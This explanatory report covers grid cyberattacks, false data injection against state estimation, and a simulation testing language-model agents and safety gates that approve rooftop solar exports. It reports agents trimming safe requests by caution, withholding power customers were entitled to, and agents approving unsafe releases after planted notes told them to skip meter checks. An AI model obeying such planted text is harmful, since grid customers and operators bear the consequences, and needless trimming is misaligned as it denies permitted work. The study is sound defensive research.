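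The two water cases had small but direct physical effects because remote access let the intruders move water. In May 2026, Poland's domestic intelligence service said that intrusions at water treatment facilities posed "a direct risk" to the continuity of supply. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* reports that the EU has attributed attempts to sabotage Polish water treatment to FSB Centre 16, the unit it blames for the attacks on the energy sector. According to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, the EU's July 2026 sanctions also covered a pro-Kremlin hacktivist group that has targeted Western water and energy utilities.

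### Has anyone attacked a state estimate or a consensus?

Much of the research on grid attacks concerns false data injection that gets past bad-data detection and distorts the state estimate. This is subtler than opening a breaker or destroying a controller, and researchers have studied it in mathematical models and simulations since at least 2009.

There appears to be no public account of such an attack on a working grid. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers sent real commands. The attackers in Poland cut off measurements at the wind and solar farms but did not replace them with plausible false ones. At the smaller CHP plant, they stopped the controllers. In all these cases, the effect was obvious within minutes or hours, even when the cause was not.

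The best-known case of falsified readings comes from another industry. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and hid the damage from operators by showing them recordings of normal readings. But it operated inside one plant and did not have to fool a calculation that compares measurements from across a grid.

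Consensus manipulation also seems to be known only from research. One likely reason is that attackers have had little opportunity. The Ukrainian distribution companies and the Polish farms took commands from a central operator, so there was no consensus to manipulate. The lack of cases is therefore very weak evidence of how well consensus schemes would withstand an attack.

Attackers may also not have needed subtler methods such as false data injection. Someone who can already open a breaker gains little by persuading the operator to open it. But if an agent acts on the measurements it reads, falsified data could cause an action that the attacker has no authority to order. Giving agents control could therefore make false data injection more attractive than it has been so far.

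Someone may also have falsified grid measurements without anyone noticing. At the smaller Polish plant, staff at first mistook the sudden loss of a turbine for a contractor's error, and a slightly wrong voltage reading would be much easier to overlook. If it led an operator to release too much solar power at noon, staff could blame the resulting high voltage on a bad forecast or an outdated network record. The known cases justify fixing passwords, remote access and backups first, but they don't justify assuming that every measurement an agent receives is genuine.

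### How much goes unreported?

The shutdown at the smaller Polish plant could easily have stayed out of the public record. Contractors were doing maintenance there at the time, and the company reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. It now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record points out that NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires much less.

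Investigators also had incomplete evidence. In Poland, the attackers reset or damaged many of the devices they had used, and the plant's staff erased more of the record by resetting the controllers, which was the quickest way to restart the plant. The investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one communications device ran older software that kept its event log through a reset. For the attack in Ukraine, SANS and E-ISAC had no recordings of network traffic and no logs from field equipment.

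Attacks on small energy sites are particularly likely to be missing from the record. A household battery or a small solar plant may have nobody who would recognise an intrusion. Dragos notes that small sites have tight budgets and that many fall below the size at which security regulations apply. It had responded to incidents at individual renewable sites before the Polish attack, which it describes as the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources.

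SANS and E-ISAC say that companies also often blame ordinary reliability problems on unrelated malicious software. For that reason, the SANS team was initially sceptical of the Ukrainian government's claim of a cyberattack, but the evidence later convinced them.

Official statistics share these problems. Holyrood reports that, in UK figures for the year to May 2026, around 75% of incidents involving critical infrastructure had suspected links to hostile states. Such figures include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and a government agency is more likely to hear about an attack on a national operator than about one on a rooftop solar installer. The public cases are good evidence of what attackers can do, but we can't use them to calculate how often attacks happen.

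### What would the same access mean for an agent?

An agent that can open breakers or change export limits would hold the kind of authority that the attackers in Ukraine stole. An attacker who stole the agent's account could send commands that look exactly like the agent's own, so a safety gate has to judge each command together with earlier ones. Opening one breaker may be routine maintenance, but a gate that checks each command separately could also approve a series of commands that disconnects 30 substations within minutes. The gate also needs its own login details, or whoever takes over the agent could switch off the gate too.

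Many agents don't need that authority. An assistant that recommends whether to approve the noon request needs to receive measurements but not send commands. After the 2015 attack, CISA recommended enforcing "monitoring only" access with hardware that passes data in one direction, because an intruder can change a software setting. It also recommended that operators control remote access and limit its duration, a principle that security standards for control systems develop further. An operator could apply both recommendations to an agent without knowing anything about its language model.

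An agent also has to handle missing data correctly. Suppose a solar farm on the feeder stops reporting, as the Polish farms did, but at noon it is still exporting power and raising the voltage. Software that treats the missing reading as zero output will calculate a voltage that is too low, and the agent may approve a release that pushes some households above 1.05 pu. An agent that keeps using the last reading could make a similar mistake if the sun has come out since. It is safer for the agent to refuse new releases on that feeder, tell the operator which site has stopped reporting, and let the inverters fall back to their preset limits when their current limits expire.

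The attempt on the relays in Kyiv shows that restoring power after an attack can be dangerous. An agent that sees a blacked-out substation and a list of open breakers might reasonably propose closing them. Before the breakers are closed, someone needs to confirm that the protection relays work, using a source the attacker could not have altered. Reconnecting equipment after an unexplained outage should therefore require a person's approval, even if the agent is normally allowed to make the same change on its own.

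In both countries, people restored service. The Ukrainian companies had staff who could operate the grid manually, and the Polish plant had staff on site and backup copies of its control programs. A company that introduces an agent to save labour could gradually lose the staff it would need if the agent failed. In 2016, CISA advised planning for a control system that actively works against safe operation. Under such a plan, a company with an agent would practise disconnecting it and running the equipment without it. The company would also need clean copies of the agent's instructions and settings to restart it safely.

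The missing evidence in Poland is a reason to copy an agent's records, including the commands it sent, to a separate system as it works. If the only copy is on the agent's computer, an attacker or an employee rushing to restore service can erase it. Without those records, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake, acted on false data or had nothing to do with a harmful command.

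An agent's working files need protection too. The attackers in Poland searched stolen emails and files for information about control systems and planned upgrades. An agent's files might contain the network records, operating procedures and login details for many sites. Attackers who stole them could skip much of the research that the attackers in Poland did separately at each target. An agent should therefore have access only to the sites and documents that its current task requires.

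Operators may have less time to notice an intruder as attackers make more use of AI. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written much of the destructive program used against the manufacturing company in December 2025, although the program's method of overwriting files was slower than a simpler one. Newer models can also plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests of ten models by the security company Frenos. Given information about an industrial target, three of the models produced a successful attack plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest US model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%. The models did not carry out these plans on real equipment. Newsweek reported that on 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since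 at least October. The intruders in Ukraine may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks before they opened a breaker. A defence that relies on having that long to find intruders is becoming harder to justify.

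## Why can a safety check approve an unsafe action when its data are wrong?

An agent and its safety gate usually work from the same state estimate and network records. If these are wrong, the gate's calculations can be correct and it can still approve a release that pushes a household's voltage above 1.05 pu.

In a simulation, Xia falsified the solar data sent to a safety check, and the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A check that also used data from smart meters that the attacker could not reach approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but it rejected 22% of the safe ones.

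### How software estimates voltages nobody has measured

Measurements from a feeder never agree exactly, because every instrument has some error. State estimation finds the set of voltages (the state) that fits all of them best. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the usual method, weighted least squares. The software chooses the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

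J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the grid model predicts for it if the state is x, and σᵢ is its typical error. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is called the residual. Dividing it by σᵢ gives more accurate instruments more influence on the estimate.

Suppose an operator has two estimates of the voltage at one house. The inverter reports 1.030 pu, with a typical error of 0.003. A calculation from the substation voltage and a forecast of household demand gives 1.045, with a typical error of 0.009. The inverter's error is a third as large, so its reading gets nine times the weight, and the best estimate is (9 × 1.030 + 1.045) / 10 = 1.0315. Subtracting this from the two original figures leaves residuals of −0.0015 and 0.0135. Dividing each residual by its typical error, squaring the results and adding them gives J = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

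Bad-data detection tests whether J is too large to result from ordinary errors. If the errors are random and of the expected size, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n the number of unknown quantities. With two measurements and one unknown, J should exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time, so a value of 2.5 raises no alarm. If the forecast had implied 1.060 instead, J would have been 10 and the software would have flagged the data. Another common test is to find the residual that is largest relative to its expected size, which helps identify the faulty instrument.

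Both tests check for disagreement, but a wrong estimate does not always produce much. If the inverter's sensor is faulty and the true voltage is 1.045, the estimate of 1.0315 is 0.0135 too low. The test still passes because the forecast is too imprecise to show that the sensor is wrong. A measurement that can't be compared with anything else can't fail the test.

Local grids have few live instruments, so few such comparisons are possible. Smart meters only partly make up for this. According to *Real-time Assessment of Distribution Grid Security through Adaptive Smart Meter Measurements* (2026), the communication links can't carry readings from all the meters in real time, so the utility receives only a selection.

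*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that coordinated false measurements can agree with the grid model and so pass bad-data detection. Researchers are still developing better tests, such as the cycle-space method, which adds constraints from the loops that power lines form. In simulations of transmission grids with 14 to 118 buses, it separated false measurements from normal ones better than methods that rely on data alone. Most distribution feeders branch outwards without forming loops, so the method would probably help less with rooftop solar.

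### How often did the ordinary gate fail?

Xia built two computer models of the same 123-bus feeder. One stands in for the real grid, and the gates cannot access its true voltages. The other is the operator's grid twin, which has the operator's records and only the measurements an operator would receive. A separate program applies each request to the hidden grid to check whether the release was really safe.

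About half of the 1,654 requests would raise the highest voltage to between 1.0505 and 1.065 pu, which is unsafe. The others would raise it to between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu. The ordinary gate runs the state estimation and both bad-data tests, adds the predicted rise to the estimated voltages, and approves the request if none exceeds 1.05 pu. The gates' decisions would be the same whether a language model agent, an optimisation program or an aggregator made the request. Xia tested language models separately.

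With accurate data, the ordinary gate worked well. It approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. The unsafe requests it approved were all less than 0.005 pu over the limit.

Xia then assumed a strong attacker, who controls everything the solar vendor's cloud reports and knows the operator's grid model and measurements. The attacker can't alter the operator's own instruments or the smart meters. With false data, the gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the experiment. Without it, the gate would have rejected 99% of them. The false data barely affected the bad-data tests. In a typical case J rose by 0.9, but an alarm required a rise of about 30. The gate also approved 83% of the requests that would have taken the voltage above 1.055.

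The bad-data detection tests worked better when the attacker controlled only the data of the aggregator making the request. The gate then approved 39% of the unsafe requests, compared with 97% without the tests. Operators therefore have reason to keep the tests and to avoid depending on one company's cloud for all their solar data.

These percentages come from one author's simulation of one feeder, and Xia deliberately chose requests that would land near the limit. A working operator would also receive many requests far from the limit, where a small error in the estimate would not change the decision, so the 95% does not predict how often a real gate would fail. The simulation also uses a single snapshot of the feeder for each request, which leaves out changes in sunshine and demand over the next few minutes.

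### Why not leave a wider margin?

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by staying further from a limit. A gate could refuse any action predicted to exceed 1.045 pu, which leaves a margin of 0.005 pu for errors. In Xia's experiment, a gate with this margin still approved 71% of the unsafe requests when the data were false, and one with a margin of 0.01 pu approved 22%. An attacker who knows the margin can adjust the false data to allow for it.

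Lowering the cut-off makes the gate reject safe requests, because all of them would bring the voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495. The gate rejected 51% of the safe requests with a cut-off of 1.045, near the middle of that range, and all of them with a cut-off of 1.04, at the bottom.

A margin would sacrifice less capacity on a feeder with few requests near the limit, but much of the capacity that a dynamic operating envelope is meant to free lies close to the limit. If the highest voltage on a feeder is already 1.038 per unit, lowering the limit from 1.05 to 1.045 reduces the room for a further rise from 0.012 to 0.007, which leaves about 40% less room for solar exports at noon. The operator would give up that capacity every day, even if no attack ever occurred.

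### Checking against an independent meter

Suppose an aggregator requests a release at noon. The state estimate puts the highest voltage near its customers at 1.030 pu, and the grid twin predicts that the release will add 0.012 pu. The ordinary gate calculates a total of 1.042 pu and approves the request. But the estimate is wrong because it relies on false solar data. A smart meter at the same place, which sends its readings through a separate system, shows 1.041 pu. The independent gate adds the same predicted rise to this reading, gets 1.053 pu, and rejects the request.

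The independent gate makes this check only after the ordinary gate has approved. It reads four smart meters and requires, for each of them:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

If a request passes, the voltage at that meter can exceed 1.05 per unit by at most the amount the meter reads too low plus the amount the twin underestimates the voltage rise. The starting voltage in the state estimate no longer affects this bound. The bound holds only where the gate has read a meter.

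After these checks, the full version of the gate makes a trial release. It lets through half or a quarter of the request and compares the actual change in voltage with the predicted change. The table shows how the versions performed.

| What the gate does | Unsafe requests approved with false solar data | Safe requests rejected with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the estimate and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
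| Adds a margin of 0.005 pu | 71% | 51% |
| Adds a margin of 0.01 pu | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the solar inverters again through the vendor's cloud | 94% | 3% |
| Compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to four smart meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| Does the same, then makes a trial release | 3.1% | 22% |

Reading the inverters again barely helped, because the second reading came through the same compromised cloud. Comparing the smart meters with the estimate helped only partly, because each meter has an error of about 0.3%. A difference of that size looks normal but can be enough to take a request over the limit. The gate did much better when it ignored the estimated voltage and recalculated the result from the meter readings.

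The choice of meters also mattered. Xia's gate reads the meters where it predicts the release will raise the voltage most, a prediction that depends mainly on the request and the network records. When it instead read the meters where the estimated voltage after the release was highest, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%, because the false data influenced which meters it read. Even in ordinary operation, according to the study of adaptive smart meter measurements, one set of meters may be unable to confirm that a feeder is within its limits when another set could.

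Meter error explains most of the rejected safe requests. In the noon example, the result of 1.053 is over the limit by 0.003, about the size of the meter's typical error, so the release might have been safe. Without the trial release, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests whose results would have been within 0.0025 pu of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.0075 and 0.01 pu away.

Adding meters makes the gate stricter. With one meter, the full gate approved 19% of the unsafe requests under attack, and with sixteen it approved 0.2%. But rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%, because every extra reading is another chance for a meter error to cross the limit. More accurate meters reduce both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the version without a trial release approved 1.4% of unsafe requests instead of 4.0%,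 and rejected 9% of safe ones instead of 36%.

The 3.1% applies to false data aimed at the ordinary gate. When Xia adapted the attack to the independent gate and tested it on new requests, the independent gate approved 20% of the unsafe ones. The simulated attacker chose from a fixed set of methods, so the rate could be higher with other methods. An operator who installs such a gate still needs to protect the solar data and the meter network.

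### Why did the same readings help less inside the estimator?

An operator could also give the four smart meter readings to the state estimator along with its other measurements. This sounds better than a separate check because the estimator would use all the evidence at once. Xia compared the two methods using the same meters and readings.

For a fair comparison, Xia adjusted both to reject 10% of the safe requests in half of the cases, then tested them on the other half. Under attack, the estimator with the extra readings approved 31.9% of the unsafe requests, and the direct check approved 8.4%. The direct check did worse here than in the table because Xia had loosened it to reject fewer safe requests. In the test half, all the gates rejected between 15% and 18% of the safe requests, which was more than intended but similar enough to keep the comparison roughly fair.

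The difference arises because least squares finds a compromise between conflicting data, and the false solar data had a stated accuracy similar to that of the four meter readings. At the metered points, the readings typically removed only 16% of the error that the attack had introduced.

In the noon example, the estimated voltage of 1.030 is 0.011 too low. Removing 16% of that error raises the estimate to about 1.032. Adding the predicted rise of 0.012 gives an expected voltage of 1.044, so the gate still approves the request. The direct check adds the same rise to the meter's reading of 1.041, gets 1.053 and rejects the request. Even with sixteen meters feeding the estimator, the gate approved 15% of the unsafe requests, about as many as the direct check approved with one meter.

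The estimator approves fewer unsafe actions if the operator gives the solar data less weight. When Xia cut the weight of everything from the vendor's cloud to 1/256 of normal, unsafe approvals fell to 10.4%, which is not clearly different from the direct check's rate. But the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust and has to tune the weights and tests. The direct check is also easier to audit, since anyone can repeat the addition for each meter.

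When only one aggregator's data were false, the estimator with reduced weights approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. Most of the solar data were still accurate, and the estimator could use them to detect the false data. Operators might reasonably use both methods.

### Errors in grid records

Incorrect records can lead a safety check to approve an unsafe action even when no attacker has altered them. Blakely (2024), in *Distribution System Model Calibration Tasks*, attributes the errors in utilities' models of local grids to maintenance, storm repairs and old record systems. For example, a crew restoring power after a storm may connect a house to a different phase, and the change may never be entered in the database.

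Blakely and Reno, in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, looked for errors in a utility's records of which phase each customer was on, using three feeders in the north-eastern US. Voltages at homes on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, so software can group homes by 15 months of smart meter readings and compare the groups with the records. About 9% of customers on the first feeder appeared to have the wrong phase in the records, compared with about 18% on the other two. The utility had already put extra work into the first feeder's records. Street-level photographs confirmed some of the errors. On one street, the records put all four transformers on the same phase, but only one was connected to it.

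Inverter settings are another source of error. Since December 2021, new inverters in Australia have had to meet a standard for how they respond to high voltage and whether they stay connected during a disturbance. The Australian Energy Market Operator estimated in *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) that installers set up only 37% of new solar systems correctly in early 2022.

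Manufacturers later removed outdated settings from their menus, which made mistakes less likely. AEMO (2025) reports that 94% of new inverters had the correct settings in early 2024, according to manufacturers' data. Smart meter data from four distribution companies, which show how inverters actually respond to voltage, gave lower figures, between 72% and 92%. AEMO suggests that the manufacturers' figure may be too high because it covers only internet-connected inverters. Installers may also have changed some settings after choosing the correct standard.

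Even a site visit may not reveal an inverter's settings. In a recent programme covering 2,532 Australian sites, inspectors could see the settings at only 42%. An inverter with correct settings may also behave incorrectly. When AEMO and university researchers tested 21 correctly set inverters in a laboratory, several failed parts of the standard's tests.

Larger plants have similar problems. MRO, one of North America's regional reliability organisations, reports in *Inverter Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* that some generator models in planning studies don't match how the plants behave. One reason is that owners don't always check the models against data from commissioning or past disturbances.

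#### Large errors may stop the estimator

A large error in the records can prevent the state estimator from producing a result. This happened on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Shortly after noon, the estimator at MISO, the grid operator for the US Midwest, stopped giving usable results because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to restart the automatic calculations.

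Staff noticed the mistake at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line had since gone out of service and its status had not reached the model. A MISO operator wrongly believed that this line was working until a phone call to the neighbouring grid operator almost an hour later. The estimator returned to full automatic operation about two minutes before the failures began to spread across the region. Without it, MISO had been unable to warn that losing one more line would cause overloads.

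An estimator can also fail because its data sources conflict. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a grid company whose estimator failed this way, with no attacker involved. The company switched to a simpler backup calculation and asked the regional coordinator to watch for dangerous failures until the estimator was working again. The incident did not affect any transmission equipment. An agent that depends on a state estimate needs a similar fallback, and its gate should stop approving new releases until the estimate is available again.

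#### Small errors can pass unnoticed

Smaller mistakes may neither stop the estimator nor trigger the bad-data tests. Xia introduced six kinds of error in records or settings and counted the unsafe requests that each gate approved.

| Error | Ordinary gate | Independent gate with trial release |
|---|---|---|
| A solar system is on a different phase from the one recorded | 42% | 12% |
| A line has 60% more impedance than recorded | 24% | 10% |
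| A voltage regulator is one step away from its reported position | 14% | 1% |
| An inverter's automatic voltage control is off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| A capacitor is on but recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
| A section of the feeder is connected to a different line | 0% | 0% |

The bad-data tests caught the last two errors whenever those errors would have led to an unsafe approval. But the ordinary gate rejected 57% of the safe requests when the capacitor record was wrong, and all of them when the connection was wrong. The feeder would have stayed within its limits, but much of its solar power would have gone unused until someone corrected the records.

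An error in a line's recorded impedance, which combines resistance and reactance, distorts the predicted rise. If the whole predicted rise of 0.012 pu came from a line with 60% more impedance than recorded, the true rise would be about 0.019 pu. An accurate meter reading before the release can't correct this, because the error is in the predicted rise that the gate adds to the reading. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) reports that a different gate also depends on its records. It approved none of the unsafe actions when its data were perfect, but 30% of them when lines could carry 20% less power than recorded.

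Phase errors are particularly hard to catch because they can affect both the twin's prediction and the meter check. The twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The records of which phase each smart meter is on may contain the same mistake, so the gate may also read the wrong meters, even if their readings are accurate. In Xia's experiment, the direct meter check reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%, and the trial release reduced them further, to 12%.

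The trial release works because it tests the prediction against the feeder's real response. If the twin predicts that half the release will add 0.006 pu at a meter, but the meter shows a rise of 0.010 pu, something in the model is wrong. A meter that always reads high or low by the same small amount doesn't affect this test, because the error cancels out when the reading before the release is subtracted from the reading after it.

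A trial can push the voltage too high, so the gate tries half the request only if that would be safe even with a rise 50% larger than predicted. Otherwise it tries a quarter. Among cases with phase errors, most of the unsafe requests that the gate still approved had been tested only at a quarter, where the unexpected change was hard to tell from random meter error. The operator could take a second reading, or try a larger release when the voltage is far enough below its limit.

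These checks take minutes because the gate has to wait for the smart meters and then read them again after the trial release. Xia suggests running the independent check only on requests that the ordinary gate estimates will land close to the limit, since the independent check almost never rejects the others. That would save time, but the operator would again rely on the estimate to decide which requests need checking.

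Whether a source is independent depends on what has gone wrong. If an attacker controls the vendor's cloud, reading the inverters again is useless. If the inverters report accurately and the problem is an outdated network record, their readings are almost as useful as those from smart meters. The operator should therefore receive any rejected request along with the readings and the check it failed. The operator may need to correct a phase label before deciding whether the aggregator can export more.

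## Do language model agents notice false data and planted instructions?

Current agents often notice false data if they can read a meter that the attacker does not control. Xia gave language model agents the noon request on the simulated feeder, along with the kind of false solar data that had defeated the ordinary gate. The agents handled unsafe requests 174 times, and the voltage never went over the limit. They did worse when a planted note discouraged them from checking, approving 3 of 87 unsafe requests. When the network records gave the wrong phase for a solar system, 5 of 69 unsafe requests ended with the voltage over the limit.

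### How Xia tested the agents

Xia ran three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the model for complex work that needs careful judgement, and Sonnet 5.5 as faster, cheaper and strongest at well-defined everyday tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends Haiku 5.5, the small model of the family, for quick, repetitive work in large volumes. Each request cost about 0.2 cents with Haiku, 5 cents with Sonnet and 7 or 8 cents with Opus, so a company with thousands of requests a day would have a reason to choose Haiku.

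An agent could fetch the request, run the state estimation and use the grid twin to predict the voltage anywhere on the feeder. It could also list the smart meters, read up to 12 of them, and make one trial release of up to half the requested power. It then had to approve the request, approve part of it, reject it or pass it to a person. Each tool labelled its output with the data and records it came from, so the agent could tell that the voltage estimate depended on the solar vendor's cloud but smart meter readings did not. As in the gate experiment, a separate program then checked the true voltage.

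There were 150 different requests. Fifty came with accurate data (27 of them unsafe), 50 with false solar data (29 unsafe), and 50 with a solar system recorded on the wrong phase (23 unsafe). The agents received each false-data request in three versions, one with a large distortion, one with a subtle distortion, and one with a planted note in addition to the false data. This made 250 tasks. Each of the three models did every task twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with checking rules in its prompt, for a total of 1,500 runs.

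Xia predicted that without a gate the agents would fail as the ordinary gate had, because their tools gave them the same estimate and twin that the gate used. For comparison, a simple script that approved every request the estimate and twin showed to be safe made the same decisions as the ordinary gate.

### Agents checked the meters without being told to

The prediction was wrong. The script approved all 29 unsafe requests under both the large and the subtle distortion. With ordinary instructions, the agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. When readings near the solar systems were higher than the estimate, the agents cited the difference and either reduced the release, rejected the request or passed it to a person.

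The agents also tended to choose useful meters. For 86% to 93% of the unsafe requests with false data, they read at least one of the three meters where the true voltage after the release would be highest. They never fully approved any of these requests, and all their partial releases stayed within the limit.

The agents did not fail in any of the 174 trials, but Xia calculates that their true failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That limit may be too low, because the trials covered only 29 different requests, each tested in two versions on three closely related models. If the models tend to succeed on the same requests, the evidence is closer to 29 independent trials, and the same formula then gives an upper limit of about 12%.

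General caution may also explain part of the result. When the data were accurate and the request was safe, the agents released only 68% to 76% of the requested power, mostly because they approved requests in part. The script released 96% when the independent gate, which adds the predicted rise to smart meter readings, checked its decisions. An agent that trims most requests will often keep the voltage within the limit even if it hasn't noticed that its data are false. The agents' explanations show that they did notice in some cases, but Xia's results don't separate the effect of noticing false data from the effect of caution.

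That caution also limits safe requests. If an aggregator asked to release 1 megawatt that the feeder could safely take, an agent would allow about 0.7 megawatts and the script with the gate would allow 0.96. The aggregator's customers would lose the difference on every such request, even if no one ever attacked the feeder.

Xia's set-up also made checking easy. The agents could directly read meters that the attacker could not alter, and the attacker did not adapt the false data to the agents' checks. All three models came from one developer, and Xia designed the tools. An agent that gets all its voltage data through the vendor's cloud has no other readings to compare them with. Xia concludes that operators should give agents an independent source of data and label where each figure comes from, even if a gate also checks the agent's decisions.

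### Why text can act as a command

False data misleads an agent about the state of the grid. Prompt injection can change what the agent does even when its data is accurate, for example by persuading it to skip a check. The attacker does not need to communicate with the agent directly. The planted text may be in a document, a web page, a ticket or a tool result (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*).

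In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to process as one sequence of text, and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking the outside material or training the model to prioritize their own instructions, but neither method creates a firm boundary.

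Older technology had a similar weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who could imitate the signals could give the network commands. According to *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), AT&T had to redesign its switches to separate the signals from the voices, and the new system became standard in the 1980s. Database programmers later found a comparable fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The fix makes the database treat whatever the user types only as data. David C thinks there may never be an equally complete fix for language models.

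A conventional program for setting export limits calculates them from the requested power, the voltages and the network data, which it reads from fixed numerical fields. It may also store and display text, such as a comment on the request or the name an installer gave an inverter, but its formula does not use that text. A false voltage could therefore lead to a wrong limit, but a persuasive comment could not. Flaws in ordinary software sometimes allow text to run as a command, as in SQL injection, but engineers can repair them.

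An agent reads the comment and the device name as language, just as it reads its instructions. It can also read contractors' maintenance tickets, the names customers give their batteries, market operators' notices and vendors' bulletins. Operators have had little reason to protect this text as carefully as a voltage measurement, because it did not affect control. Before connecting an agent, an operator therefore needs to find out who can write in each field the agent will read.

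An agent that can act on maintenance notes, such as the one about the faulty voltage regulator, can also act on false ones. Removing all free text would make the agent safer but much less useful, because it could no longer use accurate notes.

### What happened in tests with planted text?

Xia took requests that already contained false solar data and added a note in the aggregator's name to discourage the agent from checking. With ordinary instructions, Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all of them at the solar systems making the request rather than where the twin predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none.

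Sonnet's mistake shows that an agent can read the wrong meters, so a record of meter readings is weak evidence of a proper check. Xia recommends that the gate, rather than the agent, choose which meters to read. The counts of two, one and zero are too small to show which of the three models best resists planted text.

Researchers had warned about the problem before anyone tested agents in this role. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each of 423 messages from public news sources reported an incident at a renewable energy site. GPT-4 was right 93.8% of the time on the original messages, and GPT-3.5 was right 89.1% of the time. When the messages also contained planted text, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 43–52% and GPT-3.5's to 34–52%. Always answering "no" would have been right about 52% of the time.

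The attack that Li and colleagues call "bad data injection" planted text, not false measurements. The models had no tools and could only answer yes or no, so the worst result would have been a missed incident or a false report. The study also found that an insider could get a model to reveal detailed utility data that it was only supposed to summarise. An operator can prevent this by giving an agent only data that all its users are allowed to see.

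Those models are now several generations old, and developers have since made progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every published test of prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, the model that approved two unsafe requests after reading Xia's note, has also improved. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a simplified text simulation of a nuclear control room. Depending on which model ran the plant, between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

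An agent that ignores planted text may still follow a harmful order from its own user. In tests without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. An attacker who has stolen an operator's login could give the agent harmful orders directly, so a safety gate needs to check actions requested by the operator's account as well as those the agent proposes.

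David C advises designers to assume that some planted text will get through and to limit what the agent can do afterwards, using ordinary software with fixed rules rather than another language model. Filters that block known phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker can reword the text in endless ways. David C also recommends logging what the model reads and writes and every tool it calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of failed calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

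David C also favours a rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more authority than that person. For example, an aggregator may ask for a release but may not approve one. An agent that has read the aggregator's comment could therefore prepare the case for a decision, but a person, or software that had not read the comment, would have to approve the release. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an operator can't accept the risk that remains after such measures.

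### Do written rules work as well as a gate?

Writing the safety rules into the agent's prompt would take less work than building a gate. Xia tested this approach by telling the agents how to combine meter readings with the predicted rise and how to judge a trial release, without software to enforce the rules. Xia also ran the decisions that the agents had made with ordinary instructions through the independent gate. The agents did not know about the gate, so it could not have influenced their decisions.

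The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with the voltage over the limit. The last column shows the share of the requested power that the agents released when the data were accurate and the request was safe.

| Model and safeguard | False data (58 unsafe requests) | False data with a planted note (29) | Wrong phase in the records (23) | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, ordinary instructions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 73% |
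| Haiku, rules in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71% |
| Haiku, independent gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Sonnet, ordinary instructions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Sonnet, rules in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 4 | 82% |
| Sonnet, independent gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| Opus, ordinary instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| Opus, rules in the prompt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 59% |
| Opus, independent gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68% |

With the rules in the prompt, no agent approved an unsafe request because of the note. But the rules did not reliably prevent violations when the records were wrong. Across the three models, these violations rose from five to seven. Haiku's fell from four to one, and Sonnet's rose from one to four. If the rules made no difference, a change at least as large as Haiku's or Sonnet's would occur 38% of the time, so each could easily be chance.

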